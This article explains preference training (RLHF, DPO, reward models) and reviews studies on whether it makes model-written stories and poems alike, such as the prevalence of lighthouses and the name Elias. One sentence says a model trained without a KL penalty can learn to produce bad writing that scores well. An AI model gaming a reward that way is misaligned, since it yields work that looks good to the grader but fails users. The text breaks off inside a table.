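# Preference Training Without Ground Truth and the Homogenization of Creative Writing

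## What does it mean to train on preferences when no answer is correct?

Preference training is a stage in making a chatbot. A language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, produces two answers to the same request. A judge picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that judges pick. Developers adopted the method because nobody could write a formula for what makes an answer good. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was behind the success of ChatGPT. Developers use RLHF or related methods for most of what people ask of a chatbot, including stories, poems and essays.

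Creative writing is an awkward fit for preference training because no story is correct and readers' tastes differ. Researchers worry that the training narrows what models write, and that people who write with these models are starting to produce similar texts, an effect known as homogenization. Both worries stem from how the training works, which is easiest to follow with a single request, such as "Write a story."

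### From raw model to chatbot

The raw model, or base model, has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web, so it continues the text it is given and doesn't necessarily answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as in a quiz. Given "Write a story", it could produce homework exercises, a forum thread or sometimes a story.

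Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly by human writers. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, and other language models wrote most of them. After this stage, the model reliably answers the request with a story.

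The next step is to collect preference pairs. The model writes two stories, and a judge picks the better one. Some interfaces also let the judge record how much better it is. In early work at Anthropic, judges rated each pair on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie. The next stage used only which story they preferred, and ignored how strongly they preferred it. Lambert notes that in most of the popular open datasets, the judge is a strong language model rather than a person. The preferred story need not be good, since it only had to be judged better than the other one.

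From these pairs developers train a reward model. They typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for any story it receives. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to votes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose story A scores 2.0 and story B scores 1.0. For this gap of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge picks A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the judge picked A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the judge picked B. Training adjusts the scores more when the penalty is larger.

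If ten judges vote 7–3 for A, the best-fitting gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85. But few pairs get ten judges. With a single vote, a wider gap always fits better, and only what the reward model has learned from similar pairs limits it.

The last stage of RLHF turns the reward model on the language model. The language model writes stories, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model so as to maximize

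average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model this stage started from. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over stories π writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each story is under π than under π_ref. A story that training has made a thousand times likelier contributes log 1000, about 6.9. If β is 0.1, that subtracts 0.69 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the story's reward exceeds that of the usual output by roughly that much.

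Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained to maximize its score without the penalty can learn to produce bad writing that scores well. When β is small, the reward outweighs the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each story by an exponential of the story's reward. This multiplication may be one cause of the loss of variety.

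Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. In place of the reward, it uses β × log(π/π_ref), which measures how much training has raised a story's probability, and so applies the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model. Any fault in that formula as a description of taste therefore carries over to DPO.

Training recipes in 2026 are longer than this. Leading companies don't publish theirs in full, but Lambert describes repeated rounds of training, extensive reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and, at several labs, a final step that merges specialist models into one. The last training stage for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable rewards with rewards from preference models. A prompt like "Write a story" has no checkable answer, so a developer who wants to reinforce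 good stories has to base the reward on the judgement of a person or a model.

### Wrong answers and different tastes

When a question has a correct answer, such as "What is 17 times 24?", a judge who prefers 398 to 408 is wrong no matter how many people agree. Developers can even do without judges for such questions by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one and automatically labeling the correct one as preferred.

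In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat couplets and ends with love and grace. The other is looser and builds on the idea that a goldfish remembers only three seconds, so every lap of the bowl feels new. Lambert asks which is better but gives no answer, because none is correct. Two careful readers could vote differently if one likes firm rhyme and the other likes a conceit.

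Some aspects of writing can be checked. Lambert also shows a goldfish poem whose prompt required each sentence to begin with the letter g, and anyone can verify whether it does. A story can exceed its word limit or mistakenly bring back a character who died on page two. Votes on stories therefore reflect both errors and taste, and a vote without an explanation doesn't show which one the voter was responding to.

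Philosophers call the second sort of case faultless disagreement. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it as a situation in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse, though both know the two painters' work well. When people disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume that somebody is mistaken, as they would if they disagreed about how many people were in a room.

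Kölbel sets out a short argument that such cases are impossible, then tries to answer it. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made one. Many philosophers have concluded that the idea is incoherent. If Olivia only means "I prefer Matisse", neither need be mistaken, but then she and Felicity are not disagreeing. Kölbel adds that people can change their minds about a painter and decide that their old verdict was false, even though their old report of what they preferred was true. His own solution is that truth in such matters is relative to a perspective, so the mistake is to believe something untrue from one's own perspective. On both accounts, whether a vote between stories is right depends on the voter as well as on the texts, which matters more to someone collecting votes than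 the choice between the accounts.

In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, Cova and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most did not treat their own judgements of beauty as binding on others. This is evidence about what people say they believe, and the same people may still argue about a film as though one of them had to be wrong.

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives the classic reply to the idea that all tastes are equally good. Hume grants that beauty exists in the reader's mind and not in the poem, but he argues that some people are better judges than others. He says that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would look as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather,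 the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, broad experience comparing works, and no prejudice.

Preference data, as developers collect it, falls short of much of what Hume asked of critics. He thought the hurry of a first reading confuses judgement, and wanted critics to read a work more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the influences on annotators' votes, and notes that annotators may favour a longer answer because it appears more helpful. So some dissenting votes on stories are errors, and a better panel with more time would cast fewer of them.

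But Hume accepts that good critics can disagree. When a difference comes from temperament or age and is "entirely blameless on both sides", he says, there is no standard to settle it. A reader may favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some readers love simplicity while others love ornament. His best critics could split in this way over two competent stories, one plain and one ornate, and a well-trained language model produces plenty of competent stories.

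### One score for everyone

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for two judges to disagree without either being wrong. As Lambert describes it, each item has a hidden strength, and the votes are "a noisy reflection" of those strengths. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, spells out the assumption that a single reward function, the same for every judge, determines the probability of each vote. Training a standard reward model therefore means treating every split vote as noise around one true score.

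The field's vocabulary also treats variation in preference judgements as noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports simulating 300,000 votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, of which 33.6% differed from their "noiseless counterparts", the votes that would have resulted if the higher-scoring answer always won. The main trend in the results persisted despite the noise, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper hypothesizes that more samples would average the noise out. The term "noise" is fair in a simulation, because the researchers set the true scores themselves. But *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) uses similar language for people's judgements of role-play dialogue, which it describes as subjective and therefore prone to "annotation noise".

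Collecting more votes averages out carelessness, but it doesn't resolve real disagreement among readers. Imagine two towns that vote on the same pair of stories. In the first, every reader would pick A seven times in ten. In the second, 70% of readers always pick A and 30% always pick B. If each reader votes once, both towns return 70% for A, and the reward model learns the same gap of 0.85 between the stories' rewards. Yet the votes for B in the first town reflect passing moods, while those in the second come from people who will be disappointed every time they get a story like A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof of the general point that when judges differ and the data consist only of pairwise votes, no finite amount of data can identify how preferences are spread among them.

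Giving each story a single score can fail to capture even the majority's preferences. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each reader is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

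Defenders of the formula need not believe in true scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and acknowledges that real votes also reflect ambiguity, fatigue and disagreement about values. On this reading, the score gap predicts how a randomly chosen judge from the pool would vote, and a gap near zero means the judges are divided. That seems a reasonable defence of the reward model on its own, but it is weaker for RLHF as a whole, because the next stage maximizes the score instead of using the gap as a prediction. A gap of 0.85 that stood for a 7–3 split becomes 0.85 points in favour of stories like A, regardless of who asks for a story. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects on these grounds to training one reward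 model on a limited pool of annotators and then serving billions of people with the result.

There is also evidence that split votes on chatbot answers often reflect more than noise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements in two preference datasets to sensible causes, including how an answer should be laid out, when a chatbot should refuse a request, and personal taste. The original release of one of these datasets, Nvidia's HelpSteer2, leaves out the items on which annotators disagreed most, so a reward model trained on that release is not trained on the hardest cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gathered 25 votes per pair of answers to open-ended requests. Judges often split, and on some pairs the votes spread almost evenly over all the options. Some reward models give each reader or group its own score, but they are not the standard.

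### Sameness in one model, across models and among people

Training guided by a single score may make a model's outputs more alike, because they would cluster around whatever scores best. Testing this requires defining "alike", since the word covers separate findings that need separate evidence.

A single model asked for a story fifty times may use the same lighthouse keeper in most of its answers. The usual term for this is mode collapse, which always implies that the answers are narrower than some baseline, such as those of the base model or of fifty human writers. Repetition alone does not show that preference training is the cause, since the base model may have repeated itself too.

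Different models may produce similar writing. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. When mapped by meaning, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Lambert's two goldfish poems come from rival companies' models and differ in form, but both are titled "The Optimistic Goldfish" and call the fish "bright and bold". Similar preference training could explain these similarities, but so could training on similar web text or on other models' output.

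Texts by different people may also become more alike. This kind of homogenization matters most to readers, and establishing it requires texts written by people, ideally some with a model's help and some without. Jiang and colleagues raise the homogenization of human thought as a long-term concern, but they measured the output of models. Collective diversity, which is how much a set of texts by many authors varies, can fall even as each text gets better.

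None of these implies the others. Each model could repeat itself without agreeing with the rest, if one always chose "river" and another always chose "weaver". Models could also give varied answers while all drawing on the same stock of ideas. Writers might rework a repetitive model's suggestions until no trace is left, or their work might converge through fashion and schooling with no model involved. A repetitive model would most likely affect human writing through the number of people who use it. A person who asks once for a story sees only one, and can't tell that many other people received much the same story.

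## How alike is the writing of current models, and compared with what?

Researchers measure repetition by asking models for the same thing hundreds or thousands of times and comparing the answers. In one experiment, more than half of 20,000 stories contained a lighthouse. How much such a figure means depends on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

### Measures of sameness

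The simplest measure counts shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts have in common by the number of distinct words that appear in either of them, usually after setting aside words such as "the" and "in":

J = (distinct words in both texts) / (distinct words in either text)

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) prints two haiku about prison by models from different developers. One opens "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine". The first haiku has 12 content words and the second has 10. They share three of 19 distinct content words, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/19, or 0.16. Most readers would find the two poems more alike than that. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and treats "stone" and "steel" as no closer than "stone" and "dream".

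Researchers compare the meanings of texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. These numbers define an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the cosine serves as a distance, and the average distance over all pairs in a collection is called Rao's quadratic entropy.

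The cosine similarity between two texts depends on their topic, length and style as well as their ideas, and its scale varies with the embedding model, so a value of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports average similarities of about 0.3 for model-written stories, using a small embedding model called MiniLM. With an OpenAI embedding model, short answers to a single prompt often average 0.8.

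The Vendi score converts the similarities between texts into an effective number of different texts. The similarities between all n texts form an n × n table. Dividing this table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). Fifty stories score 1 if they are identical and 50 if they have no similarity at all. Two stories with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and so a score of 1.38. Any flaw in how similarity is measured also affects the score.

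The remaining measure needs no embeddings, but someone has to sort the texts into kinds. The collision probability is the chance that two texts picked at random are of the same kind. Imagine that half of a model's stories take place in a lighthouse, a quarter in a village and a quarter in a clockmaker's shop. The collision probability is

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375

Its inverse, 1/0.375 = 2.67, is the effective number of outputs, meaning that the model's settings are as varied as if it chose evenly among 2.67 of them. Some researchers calculate this number from entropy instead, which gives rare settings more weight and yields 2.83 here.

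Mozo Quesada and colleagues use a version of the collision probability for finite samples, in which the same text cannot be drawn twice. With four stories split two, one and one, only one of the six possible pairs matches, so the figure is 0.17 instead of 0.375. The result also depends on how the stories are sorted. If the clockmaker's shop counts as part of the village, the same stories have a collision probability of 0.5 when repeat draws are allowed, and an effective number of 2.

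### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of a minimal request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each. The models, as available in April 2026, were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Using small models kept the bill to $180, but Hamilton and Mimno observed the same patterns in larger models from the same families.

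The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appears in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". To find the most repeated choices, Hamilton and Mimno used another language model to extract names, places and occupations, then used a statistical method to separate a core of 11 words from the rest. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Besides the five above, they are "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor".

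The 88.3% figure is high partly because Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words for being common in these stories. The rarity of the same words elsewhere is better evidence. The table gives occurrences per million words for five of the 11.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Web fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | Stories in OLMo's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
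| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the 2,700 novels, while "baker" is eight times as frequent. Amateur stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts had rates similar to the novels. Neither comparison is exact, because the novels weren't written in response to a three-word request, and short stories that name their hero in every paragraph raise the count per million words. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a 900-fold gap.

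The last two columns come from an attempt to find where the lighthouse stories originate. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The core words were about as rare in roughly 3.9 billion pretraining documents as in novels. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (just under 4%) had at least one core word, yet the finished models use these words in nearly nine stories out of ten.

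The share of stories containing core words rose with each stage of training, from 3.0% for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Simple copying still doesn't explain the similarity, because a model that reproduced the mix of stories in any of these stages would usually write about something else. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons, and some of it is adult or crude. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the "safest" stories left, but they didn't test this.

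The trace has other gaps that are easier to fill. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer when the data had both a preferred and a rejected one, so their figures don't show whether lighthouse stories were preferred more often than they were rejected. They searched the data of only one of the four models, so it is an inference that the other three learned from similar data. The trace also doesn't show where the lighthouse stories first came from. Three-quarters of the post-training stories come from material derived from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so an earlier model may have written some of the stories that taught OLMo to write about lighthouses.

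A bare request may also exaggerate repetition, because it gives the model nothing to work with. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave 20 models and model variants a more detailed request, in which each story had to include five pictograms in a set order. They collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German across several experiments. Names still repeated when the models received no instructions about naming. Two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, as though the model chose evenly among 14 names. The most common name belonged to more than a fifth of the characters. The effective number of names ranged from about 5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to about 26 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

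Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared these names with official birth records. Leo was the most common French name in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of registered births. In the other three languages, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common registered names. Birth records are an odd comparison for fiction, since writers choose names for sound and period, and the French records go back to 1900. Stories that people wrote from the same pictograms would have been a closer comparison.

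The same study shows a weakness in counting particular words. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, collisions on those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but collisions on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, an open model from Google, switched to calling characters Hemlock. A future model could likewise replace Elias and the lighthouse with other repeated choices, and its count of the 11 core words would fall even if its writing were not much more varied.

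### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton ran a much larger experiment on poetry. They paired 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write a request for every pair, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, then answered all the requests, producing 1,130,888 poems, or about 70,000 per model.

Poems by the same model in the same form on the same topic had a higher average Jaccard similarity than poems paired at random, for every form and every model. Haiku were the most alike, averaging 0.159, almost exactly the score of the two prison haiku. Couplets were the least alike, averaging 0.082.

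All 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of their poems, but many of their other habits differed. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. One of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Models from the French company Mistral opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". These differences complicate the idea that all models are converging on one style, and a reader who tried several models would avoid some of the repetition.

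The study's main finding is that the models rely heavily on a small set of words although they can use many more, which is why Matthews and Hamilton call them lazy rather than incapable. For each model, the researchers ranked the content words by how many poems contained them. The top 1% of words accounted for between 46% and 62% of all occurrences, compared with 25% in a collection of human poems. The top 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50%, compared with 12% in the human poems. Yet each model also used many other words occasionally. Even when the researchers counted only rhymes at most two lines apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words.

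The human collection is a weak baseline, as Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge. It has only 1,442 poems, all from the Poetry Foundation's website, and they are not balanced by form or topic. Published poets probably use a wider vocabulary than most people who might write a poem. Some of the gap between 25% and 46–62% must also come from comparing 1,442 poems with 70,000, because a bigger collection contains more words that occur only once or twice, which makes its top 1% a longer list that covers more of the text. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model and repeating the calculation would remove this effect.

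The long tail of rare words also needs some discounting. It includes errors such as "eting", which appeared when a model split "fleeting" with a hyphen, and "unwavsystem", in which a stray piece of text replaced an apostrophe. Almost any writer would also use some rare words in seventy thousand poems on 248 topics. The tail does show that training has made uncommon words improbable without erasing them. That is encouraging for anyone trying to recover them, but it does little for a person who asks for one poem.

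### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Two stories can tell the same tale in different words. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind*, the study that produced the metaphors about time, used embeddings to compare meaning. It collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 prompts based on real requests to chatbots, then averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs within each set of 50. Across the 25 models in the main results, the average was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and prompt.

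Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each step to the most likely continuations that together make up 90% of the probability. The top-p cutoff probably makes the answers slightly more alike than they would be without it, although the paper describes these settings as very aggressive sampling.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average.

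Some of these prompts leave little room for invention, such as a request for another way to say "Fingers crossed that everything goes well," but they don't account for the high scores. Three people rated each prompt, and 19% of their ratings put the number of reasonable answers below three. Average similarity was 0.800 on prompts that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 on the rest. Rewording the prompts also made little difference. Average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

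To show that 0.8 is high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any writers answering the same prompt would score above that baseline. An answer about doubling the oxygen in the air and a blurb for an invented religion share neither topic nor vocabulary. Two people answering the same question would score far higher than 0.2 even if they disagreed completely.

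Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for a fairer reference, using answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 prompts, a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, and pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70. The second result matters more because the first method uses embeddings both to group the answers and to score their similarity.

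Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 therefore disappears once the answers share a prompt. But at least 61% of the pairs in the original study exceed 0.8, two to three times the share among the different-idea pairs (20% to 32%). Schaeffer and colleagues count this difference as a real effect that survives their criticism.

But the surviving effect is limited evidence that models are unusually alike. An ordinary set of answers includes some pairs that express the same idea, and the reference set deliberately excludes them. Answers from fifty people would also repeat ideas, so they would probably score as more similar than the reference too. The result confirms that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people. The comparison could also understate sameness, because models wrote all the different-idea pairs. If models share a style when they write on a given topic, that style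 raises the reference score and hides some of the sameness.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is similarly hard to interpret. The count would be one if each model's answers were distinct from those of other models, and about 22 of the 25 models if similarity had nothing to do with which model wrote an answer, as in 50 random draws. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

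Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known figure, a map on which metaphors about time fell into a river cluster and a weaver cluster. Such a map reduces embeddings to two dimensions and loses most of their information. On the shared answers, it captured only about 18% of the variation. The researchers then collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many other comparisons were less common still.

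These shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered a menu of several metaphors. Five of the 15 models wrote all of the menus, and most of the tail came from them. Among the 617 responses with a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1%, and the next most common comparison has 5.2%. The inverse of the collision probability is then about 1.4. In the original study's answers, the river has 90.2% and weaving has 3.3%. The original description was wrong about the second cluster, but the corrected one shows hardly any more variety. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they dispute the description and not the concentration. They care about the tail because the default prompt already produces alternatives, which a differently worded prompt might make more common.

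Time was also a favourable example for the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, and in a sample of labelled answers, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. Time's ranking depends on the measure, however. It was the least varied of the 12 topics by average similarity within each model, but one of the most varied by effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score that counts how many directions the answers spread in. Its effective rank was high because the few answers that departed from the usual river metaphor did so in many different ways.

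Schaeffer and colleagues agree with the original study on how similar a model's answers are to each other. They found an average similarity of 0.805 across their own 15 models and 12 topics. Newer models show no sign of having become more varied by this measure.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues word several claims more cautiously. They now describe "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" instead of "two primary clusters", and they say the figure for unrelated prompts is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". They had concluded that solutions were needed at the level of training, but now call training one component of a broader approach. They still describe the Hivemind effect as pronounced and leave its cause open, listing pretraining data, preference training and memorization among the possibilities.

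### Choosing a comparison

A lighthouse in half of all stories is a sign of sameness only if we expect the stories to vary more than that. Each available comparison sets a different expectation and so answers a different question.

Answers to unrelated prompts set the bottom of the similarity scale. They can show that an embedding model separates topics, and answers to the same prompt that scored no higher would have nothing to do with the question, but they are of little use for measuring repetition. Answers that give different ideas on the same prompt are a better baseline, because they indicate how much similarity comes from answering the same request. Someone still has to decide when two ideas are different, and cosine similarity helps only modestly. Given one pair of answers that shares an idea and one that doesn't, it scores the pair with the shared idea higher about 73% of the time.

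Existing human writing, such as novels or birth records, can show that a choice is rare outside model output, which is enough to establish that the preference for the name Elias is peculiar to models. But it can't show how varied people's answers to the same prompt would be, because the people who wrote it weren't answering that prompt. For example, the metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. If most people asked for a metaphor about time would also say "a river", the models are reproducing a human habit.

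Human stories written to the same prompts would provide a baseline, and they could come from one writer or from many. One writer who produced fifty stories would surely repeat some names and settings, so this comparison would test whether a model is more repetitive than a person. Fifty writers with one story each would be a harder standard for a model to match. It would also be more relevant to homogenization, since a single model now supplies stories to people who might otherwise have read or written fifty different ones. Such a collection is difficult to make. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers on three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use it as a baseline.

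The last comparison is between a model and its own base model. Both share the same pretraining data, so the comparison can show whether post-training narrowed the range of writing. However, a base model may ramble or ignore the request, which can make its output more varied without making it better. The comparison also doesn't show whether people would be more original. Matthews and Hamilton sampled only fully trained models, and Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's training data but didn't generate stories from its base model. Jiang and colleagues plan to make this comparison in future work.

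## At which stage of training is variety lost?

Developers can save a copy of a model after each stage of training, ask every copy for the same story, and see when the answers begin to resemble one another. An influential early study attributed the loss of variety to RLHF. A more detailed study from 2026 found that the largest loss usually comes earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers. For stories, that stage accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss.

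### The early case against RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after RLHF on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers varied in wording, in meaning, and in whether they contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety among summaries of the same post and, to a lesser extent, among summaries of different posts.

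Kirk and colleagues' result for instructions was weaker. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, describe it as no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues also used the fine-tuned model as their baseline, so they could not detect any variety lost between the base model and the fine-tuned one. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues measured each step of a controlled training pipeline in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's next-word predictions and on the variety of its finished answers.

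### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied OLMo 3, the open model whose training data Hamilton and Mimno searched for lighthouses. Its developers released copies from every stage of three training routes. The study covers 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model.

The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model first learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, in supervised fine-tuning. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly, and its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including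 several GPT models. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues gave every copy 15 tasks, including school mathematics, programming, news summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured variety by distinct word sequences, cosine distance between embeddings, logical contradiction and the Vendi score. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

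| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's loss of variety came almost entirely before preference training. The Instruct model lost less at first and more during DPO, and the two finished with nearly the same variety. DPO removed 4 points from the Think model and 23 from the Instruct model, so it does not always remove a fixed share of a model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two teachers with similar training cover a small part of the range of possible answers, and a model that imitates them well becomes about as narrow as they are, which leaves little variety for DPO to remove.

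The same explanation would fit the uneven results from 2023. The summarization model was trained on summaries written by people, while the instruction model was trained on answers from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. RLHF may have had less variety to remove from the instruction model, though Kirk and colleagues did not test this.

So the example answers, rather than preference training, are responsible for part of the loss of variety. But preference training may still cause some of the loss during fine-tuning, because the teachers had already been through post-training, which for DeepSeek-R1 included rewards from preference models. If preference training made a teacher's answers less varied, a student trained on them would become less varied too, and the loss would be attributed to the student's supervised fine-tuning.

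The evidence about the data is also less direct than it appears in the table. The Instruct model was fine-tuned from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, rather than from the base model. The −38 is therefore a net figure, and fine-tuning on the broader data restored some of the variety that the first round had removed (about 40% of it on the median task). A model that has already been narrowed may respond to fine-tuning differently from the base model. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, so the number of teachers was not the only difference. Karouzos and colleagues say that the data "co-varies" with the pattern of loss, and leave direct experiments on the data to future work.

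These results all come from one model family at one size. Other families may lose variety at a different stage. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of narrative generation by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which variety dropped most steeply at DPO.

### What happened to the stories

The creative task used 500 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. The table gives the results at each stage. The Vendi score is the effective number of different stories among the 16. The last column is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the new model's story to the base model's.

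| Model | Embedding distance | Distinct word sequences | Vendi score | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.23 | 6.9 | – |
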